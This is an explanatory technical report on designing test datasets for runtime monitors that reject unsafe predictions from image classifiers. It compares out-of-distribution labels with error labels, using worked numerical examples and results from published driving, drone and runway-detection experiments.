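# How to build test data for a monitor that rejects a classifier's unsafe predictions

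## What is a monitor, and what must its test data show?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit 30". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They make mistakes that nobody can list in advance, sometimes with complete confidence. In a self-driving car, a surgical robot or a drone looking for a place to land, one such mistake can injure people. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, also called a safety monitor, which accepts or rejects each of the classifier's predictions while the system is running.

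A rejection has consequences too, because the system then has to do something else. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), describes the usual fallbacks as handing control to a human driver or braking. Handing over is dangerous when there is no time to react, and braking is dangerous on a highway.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) ran three published monitors on 79 test datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor, although each had beaten its rivals in the paper that introduced it. The comparison was somewhat harsh because the classifier was a small network of an old design and the team had to choose the rejection cut-off for two of the monitors. Still, good results on one team's test data clearly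 did not carry over to another's.

In this report, a monitor accepts or rejects each individual prediction. Industry uses the word "monitoring" more broadly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies in which it covers problems ranging from slow responses to unfair treatment of particular groups.

In symbols, $f$ is the monitored classifier, $x$ an input, $f(x)$ the class that $f$ predicts and $\Omega(x)$ the true class. The monitor $m_f$ is a second classifier with two possible answers, 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the perfect monitor as

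$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two networks with different weights make different mistakes, so the perfect monitor for one is not perfect for the other. A monitor's test results therefore hold only for the classifier it was tested with.

Here, "positive" means "should be rejected". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way and warns that other papers reverse it, which swaps the meaning of several measures. Researchers also disagree about which inputs should count as positive. The figures below use the formula above, which counts exactly the inputs that $f$ gets wrong.

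### The score and the threshold

Most monitors give each input $x$ a number, the rejection score $s(x)$, and reject the classifier's prediction when the score exceeds a threshold $t$.

One of the simplest scores comes from the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed for this purpose in 2016. The last layer of a classifier gives one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

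$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The MSP is the largest $p_k$. A low value is suspicious, so the rejection score is $s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$. Take an invented classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse, and two photographs:

| Input | Raw numbers (cat, dog, horse) | After softmax | MSP | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | 4.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
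| Dog at dusk | 1.2, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | 0.449 | 0.551 |

The classifier predicts "cat" both times. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor accepts the first prediction, which is correct, and rejects the second, which is wrong. With a threshold of 0.6 it would accept both, and with a threshold of 0.05 it would reject both.

A photograph of a frog could produce the same raw numbers as the cat in daylight. Its score would then be 0.064, and the monitor would accept "cat". This is a known weakness of softmax, which often yields overconfident predictions. As Ferreira and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey, softmax only rescales numbers. Other monitors compute their score from the network's hidden layers, for example from the distance between a new input and the training examples. The same test data can be used for any score, because an evaluation needs only the score for each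 image and a label that records whether $f$ was right.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once the threshold is fixed, every prediction falls into one of four boxes.

| | $f$ is wrong (positive) | $f$ is right (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | Error rejected: true positive (TP) | Correct prediction rejected: false positive (FP) |
| Monitor accepts | Error missed: false negative (FN) | Correct prediction accepted: true negative (TN) |

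The standard measures are ratios of these four counts, or combinations of such ratios.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $\dfrac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | Share of errors that the monitor rejects |
| Specificity | $\dfrac{TN}{TN+FP}$ | Share of correct predictions that it accepts |
| False rejection rate | $1-\text{specificity}$ | Share of correct predictions that it rejects |
| Precision | $\dfrac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | Share of rejections that hit an error |
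| F1 | $\dfrac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$ | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| g-mean | $\sqrt{\text{recall}\cdot\text{specificity}}$ | Geometric mean of recall and specificity |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, needs no threshold. The curve plots recall against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half:

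$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is an input that $f$ gets wrong and $x^-$ is one that it gets right. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about errors, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Papers on monitors report AUROC more often than any other metric. Dang and colleagues object that a high AUROC only suggests that a good threshold exists. An engineer may not find that threshold before deployment, and a monitor with good scores and a bad threshold can still leave the system unsafe.

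### Two duties

All of these measures relate to two goals. A monitor should make the system safer by catching errors, and it should keep the system available, meaning able to do its work, by letting correct predictions through. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since a monitor could catch every error by rejecting all predictions or preserve full availability by accepting them all.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) turns the two duties into three quantities. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the system loses. In general, these depend on everything that happens after a prediction, which engineers can rarely compute. For a plain classifier, the paper simplifies by counting each missed error as one unit of lost safety and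 each wrongly rejected prediction as one unit of lost availability. On a test set of $n$ images, the three quantities then become $TP/n$, $FN/n$ and $FP/n$. Dividing safety gain by the share of errors gives recall, and dividing availability cost by the share of correct predictions gives the false rejection rate.

In an experiment from the same paper, two monitors performed both duties badly. The classifier was a small network with 79% accuracy on the test images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the team altered the brightness of those images to create difficult inputs. One monitor used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The first two add up to the share of wrong predictions, 32.4%, so this monitor caught about 57%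 of the errors and rejected about 45% of the correct predictions. A second monitor used features from the classifier itself and scored 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154 on the same three measures. Its availability cost was about half as large, but it did no better than rejecting 23% of all images at random, because it caught about 23% of the errors and rejected about 23% of the correct predictions.

The simplification treats every error as equally bad, although reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30" is far worse than reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20". It also assumes that a wrong rejection never reduces safety. Guerin and colleagues give a counterexample from drones, where rejecting a good landing zone in an emergency may leave no other safe place to land.

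The 2025 survey adds a third requirement, that the monitor run within the time and hardware available. This constraint matters, since the monitor took about 96% of the processing time per image in the 2021 benchmark of Ferreira and colleagues. But it can be checked by timing the monitor, and it has little effect on which test images to choose.

### In-distribution data and three threats

Two kinds of test data cover the two duties. The first is in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally: the joint distribution of inputs and classes is the same in training and testing, $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$. Nobody can verify that for photographs, so in practice researchers use the held-out test split of the dataset on which $f$ was trained. Most of $f$'s predictions on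 this split are correct, so researchers can use it to check for over-rejection. Even the best classifiers misread a few ordinary images, and a monitor ought to catch these errors too.

The second source is the threat set, test data that represent one kind of input likely to make $f$ fail. Researchers mostly use three kinds.

**Novelty** covers inputs whose true class is not among the classes that $f$ can output. For example, if a driving system was trained on street scenes with no class for animals, any class it predicts for a dog crossing the road will be wrong.

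**Covariate shift** covers inputs that look different from the training data but still belong to a known class. An example is images of snow or fog given to a car's classifier that was trained on images from clear weather. The distribution of images changes while the relation between image and class stays the same, so each image still has a correct class, and $f$ may well predict it.

An **adversarial perturbation** is a change, usually small, that someone makes to an input to cause a wrong prediction. The change can be physical, as when an attacker paints black lines on a road so that a car mistakes them for lane markings. Covariate shift, such as dirt on the camera, may alter just as many pixels, but nobody intends it to fool the network.

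Ferreira and colleagues used five categories in 2021, adding noise (images mildly degraded by small sensor failures or interference) and anomalies (images too corrupted to have meaning, such as a completely black frame). Naveed and colleagues still listed five in 2025. The survey from the same year puts sensor failures under covariate shift, along with weather and lighting. This is clearly right for noise, because a grainy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But a black frame has no true class on the list, so under the definitions above it belongs with novelty, and every prediction on it counts as an error. Some images fall between these two cases, where some people would still recognise the content and others would not. Guérin and colleagues concede that it is not easy to decide whether a heavily corrupted image should keep its label.

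"Semantic shift" also means different things in different papers. Tamang and colleagues use it for novelty, the arrival of new classes, as when a classifier of dogs and cats receives a fox. The 2025 survey uses it for known classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats shown to a detector trained on summer pictures. The winter coats fit the definition of covariate shift, for which Tamang and colleagues give the similar example of a dog in a raincoat.

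*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) still uses the distinction between covariate shift and new content, and applies its framework to finding the runway in images taken during a landing. It adds a threat that comes from engineering practice, inputs that violate the system's specified operating conditions, such as an approach in weather the system was not designed for.

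### The basic design, with numbers

Dang and colleagues build each evaluation set from in-distribution data plus one threat. The in-distribution data shows whether the monitor rejects too much, and using a single threat shows which kind of input the monitor fails on. They split the in-distribution test data at random into two halves, one for choosing the threshold and one for the evaluation. Their study covered three datasets of small images, two network architectures, four monitors and nine threats, three from each category. The work that established this design dates from 2021 to 2024 and also used mostly small images.

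In an invented example, the in-distribution evaluation half has 5,000 images, of which $f$ classifies 4,650 correctly and 350 wrongly. This is the size of half the CIFAR10 test split, and one of the networks in the study by Dang and colleagues reached the same 93% accuracy on that split. Each of the three threat sets also has 5,000 images. On the novelty set, $f$ is wrong every time. On the shifted set, it is right 2,750 times and wrong 2,250 times. This 55% accuracy is close to what Guérin and colleagues measured for a network on CIFAR10 images brightened by a factor of three. On the adversarial set, $f$ is right 500 times and wrong 4,500 times.

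| Evaluation set | Images | Errors (should be rejected) | Correct predictions (should be accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution + novelty | 10,000 | 350 + 5,000 = 5,350 | 4,650 |
| In-distribution + shift | 10,000 | 350 + 2,250 = 2,600 | 4,650 + 2,750 = 7,400 |
| In-distribution + adversarial | 10,000 | 350 + 4,500 = 4,850 | 4,650 + 500 = 5,150 |

Suppose a monitor rejects 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions in the set with shifted images. It then rejects 2,080 errors and misses 520. It also rejects 740 correct predictions and accepts 6,660. Recall is 0.80 and specificity is 0.90, which gives a g-mean of 0.85. Precision is 2,080 out of 2,820 rejections, or 0.74, which gives an F1 of 0.77.

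If the monitor had exactly the same recall and specificity on the other two sets, its g-mean would stay at 0.85, but its precision would rise to 0.88 with the adversarial images and 0.90 with the novel ones, and its F1 would rise to 0.84 and 0.85. Errors make up about half of those two sets but only 26% of the set with shifted images, so a larger share of the predictions it rejects would be wrong, even though it would be no better at telling errors from correct predictions.

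## Which inputs should the monitor be expected to reject?

The error counts in the last table come from comparing each prediction of $f$ with the true class. Many papers on monitors instead label every image from a threat set as one to reject and every image from the in-distribution test split as one to accept, whatever $f$ predicts. The same rejections can look excellent under one labelling and poor under the other.

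### Two ways to label the same images

Let $D_{ID}$ be the set of all inputs from the same distribution as the training data. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) setting, the perfect monitor is

$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_{ID} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the error-detection setting, the perfect monitor is $m_f^*$ from the previous section, which rejects exactly the inputs $f$ gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that $f$ classifies correctly its model scope, $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, so error detection is also called out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. Unlike $D_f$, $D_{ID}$ depends only on the task and the training data.

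For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, the labels look like this:

| Case | Example | OOD setting | Error-detection setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, $f$ right | Ordinary photo of a cat, prediction "cat" | Accept | Accept |
| In-distribution, $f$ wrong | Ordinary photo of a cat, prediction "dog" | Accept | Reject |
| Threat, $f$ right | Overexposed photo of a cat, prediction "cat" | Reject | Accept |
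| Threat, $f$ wrong | Photo of a frog, prediction "cat" | Reject | Reject |

The labels differ for errors on ordinary images and for correct predictions on threat images. When the threat is novelty, they differ only for errors on ordinary images, because $f$ cannot correctly classify a novel object such as a frog.

Any monitor can be evaluated in either setting. OOD labels use unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, because networks usually do well on data that resembles their training data and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues accept this as a rough tendency, but they object to using a proxy when researchers can easily find the actual errors by running $f$ on the labelled images they already have.

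### How well does a perfect OOD detector catch errors?

Suppose a monitor rejects every image from outside the training distribution and none from inside it. In the OOD setting, its recall and precision are both 100%. On the invented set with shifted images, it rejects all 5,000 shifted images and none of the 5,000 ordinary ones, so it catches the 2,250 errors on shifted images and misses the 350 on ordinary images. Its recall of errors is 2,250/2,600, or 86.5%. The classifier was correct on 2,750 of the 5,000 rejected images, so the monitor's precision is 45%.

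The same calculation for all three invented sets gives:

| Evaluation set | Errors rejected | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Recall | Precision | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution + novelty | 5,000 | 350 | 0 | 93.5% | 100% | 0% |
| In-distribution + shift | 2,250 | 350 | 2,750 | 86.5% | 45% | 37.2% |
| In-distribution + adversarial | 4,500 | 350 | 500 | 92.8% | 90% | 9.7% |

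These figures follow from the accuracy of $f$ and the size of the sets. With $n_T$ threat images, $n_{ID}$ in-distribution images, and error rates $e_T$ and $e_{ID}$ on the two groups, a perfect OOD detector has

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_T\, e_T}{n_T\, e_T + n_{ID}\, e_{ID}}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_T.$$

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on real classifiers. They used three sets of small images as in-distribution data: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They combined each with nine threat sets, three for each kind of threat, which made 27 OOD datasets. They tested each dataset with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios. They knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

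Even on novelty, where OOD labels should work best, the median recall of the classifier's errors was below 0.93, so the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these scenarios. On shifted and adversarial inputs, recall was even lower, and precision, which is always 1 on novelty, dropped considerably.

By the formula, with sets of equal size, a recall of 0.93 on novelty corresponds to a classifier that errs on about 7.5% of ordinary images. If the invented novelty set had 500 images instead of 5,000, the perfect detector would still miss the 350 errors on ordinary images, and its recall would fall from 93.5% to 58.8%. Researchers usually include far more threat images than a working system would encounter. Where threats are rare, most errors may occur on ordinary images, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of those errors.

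The labels also affect which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired results. Four of the monitors compute their score from the classifier's last layer. The other two use hidden features. One measures the distance to each class's training examples, and the other, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features and rejects whatever falls outside. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall with error labels, but not with OOD labels. The benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the network before computing a score, were also clearer with error labels. Although the comparison gave every score its best possible F1 threshold, it shows that a team choosing among these monitors by their OOD results could pick the wrong one for catching errors.

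The definition of a positive also matters when engineers build a monitor, because many monitors learn what is normal from the training data of $f$. A ResNet in the same study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Engineers can keep those images when fitting a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, but should remove them if the monitor is meant to detect errors, so that it doesn't learn to treat them as normal. When the team removed misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the monitor's mean recall of errors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, although the statistical test did detect a slight loss.

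### Where does the training distribution end?

To use OOD labels, researchers must decide which images lie outside $D_{ID}$. For novelty, they can check the list of classes. For shifted images, they must decide how large a shift puts an image outside $D_{ID}$. This is difficult because a shift may have little effect on accuracy. A network that Guérin and colleagues tested still classified 80% of CIFAR10 images correctly after the team doubled the images' brightness. Adversarial changes raise the same difficulty, since changing a few random pixels may cause a few more errors without amounting to an attack.

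One team built an OOD test set by asking two people to examine candidate images and keeping those that both considered OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images people find strange are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that this procedure leaves out borderline cases. They consider another definition, under which a set of images is OOD when the accuracy of $f$ on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous once the level is chosen, but it applies to a whole set and gives no label for a single image. Because it also depends on $f$, it loses the convenience of OOD labels that are independent of the classifier.

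A more basic difficulty comes from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ comes from outside the training distribution are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}.$$

Training data can provide an estimate of $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, but not of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers. The in-distribution numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the OOD numbers follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the in-distribution data ranks −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. A wrong model, centred far to the left, separates the two groups better because it ranks larger numbers as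 more suspicious. If the OOD numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would rank all the numbers in the worst possible order.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks. They selected the feature directions that best separated ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from one set of unfamiliar images. Using only those directions improved detection on that set but worsened it on two others. "Unfamiliar" therefore has no usable meaning until someone specifies which unfamiliar inputs might arrive. Test builders have to name the threats under either kind of label, but with error labels, the correct answer for each image no longer depends on how they separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

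### What OOD detectors respond to

Guérin and colleagues ask whether a perfect OOD detector would be useful. Li and colleagues ask whether the usual methods can detect OOD inputs at all, and argue that those built on an ordinary classifier cannot do so reliably. Methods based on hidden features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Methods based on the last layer, such as MSP, measure the classifier's uncertainty about which of its known classes is correct. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution from the training data.

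In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its hidden layer. A distance-based score separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

The failure persists in larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Monitors that used last-layer scores, including MSP, accepted on average more than 60% of the OOD images. To estimate the best result that any feature-based method could reach, they also trained a simple classifier directly on features from both in-distribution and OOD images, which no real monitor could do. On a difficult set of unfamiliar ImageNet-like photographs, its error (1 − AUROC) was more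 than 5% even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

This criticism applies only partly to error detection. Classifiers are unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, for which more than one class name would be correct. Scores from the last layer separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the photographs are in-distribution. But if the monitor is meant to catch errors, uncertainty about an ambiguous photograph may be a good reason to reject the prediction. This depends on how often $f$ gets such photographs wrong, which the OOD labels do not record.

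One of their language experiments raises a similar doubt. A model trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on uncertainty scores, set to accept 95% of in-distribution pairs, accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and accepting a correct judgement counts as a mistake only when the test labels mark every out-of-distribution (OOD) input for rejection.

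If a network that was never trained on dogs confidently classifies a dog as a cat, the monitor should reject the prediction whether the test data labels unseen classes or wrong predictions as unsafe. A monitor that cannot tell such dogs from real cats fails under both labellings, so the evidence from Li and colleagues on unseen classes also counts against it as an error detector.

They also conclude that flagging inputs just because they are shifted is of little use, since engineers often want a classifier to handle photographs from a different hospital or a noisier camera. Training for detection can even make the classifier worse at handling such inputs. Outlier exposure, a common technique, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. In their experiment with a CIFAR10 classifier, it improved detection on most of the novelty sets but reduced accuracy on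 shifted images by more than 10%. An evaluation with only OOD labels would not show this drop in accuracy.

### From wrong predictions to accidents

Error labels are closer to what matters for safety than OOD labels, but a wrong prediction is still not an accident. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, the three quantities from the previous section, also allow engineers to count consequences directly. Guerin and colleagues start from two kinds of return. The safety return $R^S(x)$ adds up how safe the system is at each moment after the prediction on $x$, and the mission return $R^M(x)$ adds up how much of its task it completes. On $n$ test inputs, the three quantities are

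$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_{f}(x_i)\big)$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^S_{\Omega}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R^M_{f}(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\big).$$

The subscript $f$ stands for the system without a monitor, $f,m$ for the system with one, and $\Omega$ for an imaginary system whose predictions are always right. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

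For a plain classifier, Guerin and colleagues use returns of 0 and 1, which give the simple counts from the previous section. The safety return is 0 when the monitor accepts an input labelled "reject", and the mission return is 0 when it rejects an input labelled "accept", so the scheme works with either labelling.

They scored their brightness experiment under both labellings. With OOD labels, every altered image counts as one to reject. The monitor built on an auto-encoder then had a much higher safety gain than the one built on the classifier's own features, which suggests that it was better at recognising altered brightness. It also had the higher safety gain with error labels, so the choice of labels did not change which monitor did better on that measure. Its residual hazard was 0.156 with OOD labels, close to the 0.140 it had with error labels, although the two figures count different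 images. Rejecting an altered image that $f$ had classified correctly counted as a success with OOD labels but added to the availability cost with error labels.

The gap between labels and consequences was much wider in a driving simulation. A simulated car used a neural network to detect pedestrians and braked when one appeared in its path. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The team added twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain and sun flare, at several intensities, giving 53 runs of 220 frames each. The monitor checked for low contrast and for objects that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and the car stopped as soon as the monitor rejected a frame.

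A second experiment used a drone that had to choose an emergency landing zone from an aerial image. The team tested its monitor on 70 original images and five altered versions of each, 420 in total. It scored how well the monitor rejected unsafe candidate zones, then how safe the selected zone was. It left out availability cost because only safety matters in an emergency landing.

| Experiment | What the team scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
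|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | Zone finally selected | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The pedestrian monitor did well on detection errors, catching about 76% of them and rejecting about 9% of the frames without one. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. That is roughly eight accidents, of which it prevented about four, so "half" is a rough estimate.

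Availability falls so much because the car brakes after a rejection, which ends the run and loses all the remaining driving time. If the monitor wrongly rejects frame 44 of a 220-frame run that would otherwise have continued to the end, the car loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run. In the frame-by-frame score, the same mistake counts as one frame in 220. A car that could slow down briefly and then drive on would lose much less availability with the same monitor and test images.

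In the drone experiment, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the team scored candidate zones, but only about a third when the team scored the selected zone. The first score doesn't count the danger of wrongly rejecting a good landing zone. On some images, using the monitor was less safe than using no monitor.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies all three of these quantities to a monitor for a car's perception system. For an image classifier that isn't part of a particular machine, nobody can calculate the consequences, and error labels are the closest a test set can get to them. Once engineers know what the system will do after a rejection, they should replace the returns of 0 and 1 with returns that reflect that response.

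### Arguments for OOD labels

OOD labels still have the advantage that they do not depend on $f$, so researchers can publish a test set once and use it for every classifier. Error labels must be recomputed for each classifier, but for most test sets this takes little work. The true class of each image is as reusable as an OOD label, and running $f$ once over the images then gives the error labels. Images from novel classes do not need a class name, since every prediction on them is wrong. OOD labels save much effort only when someone has collected photographs under new conditions and nobody has yet identified what they show.

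Reusing the labels also hides differences in how often a rejection catches an error. Suppose one classifier is right on 55% of the shifted images and another on 90%. A perfect OOD detector gets a perfect OOD score with both, but 45% of its rejections catch an error with the first classifier and only 10% with the second. Engineers would have to repeat the evaluation for a new classifier anyway. The driving simulations in *impact of machine learning on safety monitors* showed that improving the car's controller could make a separate safety monitor less effective.

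Another argument is that a correct prediction on an unfamiliar image may be luck. If so, a monitor that rejects it has done nothing wrong, since the next similar image could produce an error. The invented shift set shows how hard this is to assess. Suppose $f$ really recognises a share $k$ of the images and guesses evenly among ten classes on the rest. An accuracy of 55% then means

$$k + \frac{1-k}{10} = 0.55,$$

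so $k = 0.5$, and luck accounts for only 250 of the 2,750 correct predictions. But networks often hesitate between two similar classes, such as cat and dog. If $f$ guesses between two classes each time, $k$ falls to 0.1 and luck accounts for 2,250 of them. Accuracy alone cannot show which description is closer to the truth.

OOD labels do not solve this problem, because they put a reliable prediction on a slightly brighter image in the same category as a lucky guess. A better approach is to decide how much worse a missed error is than a wrong rejection. If it is $c$ times as bad, rejecting an entire group of images is better than accepting it whenever the error rate of $f$ on that group is above $1/(1+c)$. If both mistakes are equally bad, this limit is 50%, and the 45% error rate on the shifted images does not justify rejecting them all. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the limit drops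 to about 9%, and rejecting them all is clearly better than accepting them all. A cautious engineer may therefore choose to reject everything unfamiliar, but needs the error labels to check whether that is better than accepting it.

The strongest argument is that an aircraft component may be approved only for certain conditions, and the system must not rely on it outside them, however accurate it is. Error labels cannot capture this rule because they mark a correct prediction as safe to use even when it was made outside the approved conditions. OOD labels cannot capture it either, because they are based on the training data, which may not match those conditions.

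### Specified operating conditions

Engineers call the approved conditions the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is intended to operate safely. Dario and colleagues quote the European Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which covers the conditions under which an AI component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on place, environment and time of day.

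For their runway detector, the specified conditions require a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside a defined approach cone, at most three nautical miles from the runway and within set angles. The team checked an existing collection of 12,212 training images and found only 7,868 (64%) inside the cone. If the network had been trained on the full collection, thousands of images from outside its operating conditions would have been in-distribution. The team removed them before training.

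Their paper, which appeared in April 2026 and which they presented at a pattern recognition conference that August, sorts monitors by what they examine:

- An ODD monitor checks the specified conditions before the network runs, usually with fixed rules and often with data from other sensors, such as the aircraft's position.
- An OOD monitor looks for inputs that meet the specified conditions but differ from the training data. It may use only the input and related measurements, never the network's internal features or its output.
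- An OMS monitor uses the network's features or output to look for signs of failure. Researchers should always evaluate it with error labels.

This classification moves many well-known "OOD detectors", including MSP and the distance-based methods, into the OMS category because they all depend on what the network computes. An unusual value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues reached a similar view of these methods in a different way. The classification is less helpful for adversarial inputs, which Dario and colleagues mention as one cause of in-distribution errors. A deliberately altered image does not come from the same source as the training data, so a test set should keep such images separate from ordinary ones.

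The team then built one simple monitor of each kind. The ODD monitor checked the approach cone, the OOD monitor compared four image properties, such as brightness, with the training data, and the OMS monitor examined values from the network's last layer. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues scored all three monitors with error labels. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

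| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than random rejection at detecting errors, since they rejected correct predictions almost as often as wrong ones. Only the OMS monitor clearly rejected wrong predictions more often. The safety gains nearly add up when the monitors work together, but even random rejections would add up in this way, so this is weaker evidence than it looks for Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the three kinds complement each other. Three monitors that caught errors independently at these rates would together catch about 51%, slightly more than the 48% in the experiment.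 Dario and colleagues themselves judge that the monitors reject too many correct predictions for safety-critical use.

A second experiment used artificially degraded versions of the same images. With mild random noise, the network was still right on 68% of them, but the OOD monitor rejected 99.8%. This would be an almost perfect result with OOD labels, but with error labels, the monitor caught every error and also rejected nearly every correct prediction. The OMS monitor missed most of the errors, catching 12% of them and rejecting 17% of the correct predictions. With the strongest noise, it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct predictions. It probably missed so many errors because it examines the boxes that the network draws around runways, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway completely and draws no box.

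Dario and colleagues find the many rejections of degraded images acceptable because such images are rare in practice. For fog, a better justification is that their own specification excludes it. The OOD monitor had an availability cost of 0.666 in the strongest fog, although the system was never supposed to operate in those conditions. The ODD monitor could not catch these images because the dataset had no weather data.

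The ODD monitor's availability cost of 0.159 has the same problem. This monitor rejects images taken outside the approach cone, as the specification requires, and the network was right on 78% of them, almost the same as its 80% on all images. With error labels, rejecting each of those correct predictions counts as a loss. If a system has specified operating conditions, its test set should therefore record whether each image meets them, along with its true class and $f$'s prediction. Engineers can then check separately that the system rejects everything outside the conditions, and calculate recall and the false rejection rate only on the images inside them. In the runway experiment, this would reduce the ODD monitor's availability cost to zero.

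## How does held-out in-distribution data reveal over-rejection?

Engineers need correct predictions from $f$ to calculate a false rejection rate, but a threat set may contain none. On the invented novelty set, all 5,000 predictions are wrong. A monitor that rejects every input therefore has a recall of 100%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 1 on that set, the same as a perfect monitor. Its specificity is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

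The shifted and adversarial sets contain 2,750 and 500 correct predictions, respectively, so a monitor that rejects everything would have a false rejection rate of 100% on both. However, the images in these sets are unusual, and a monitor could reject most of these correct predictions while accepting nearly all of those on ordinary images. When most of a system's inputs are ordinary, the number of correct predictions it loses depends mainly on how the monitor treats ordinary inputs.

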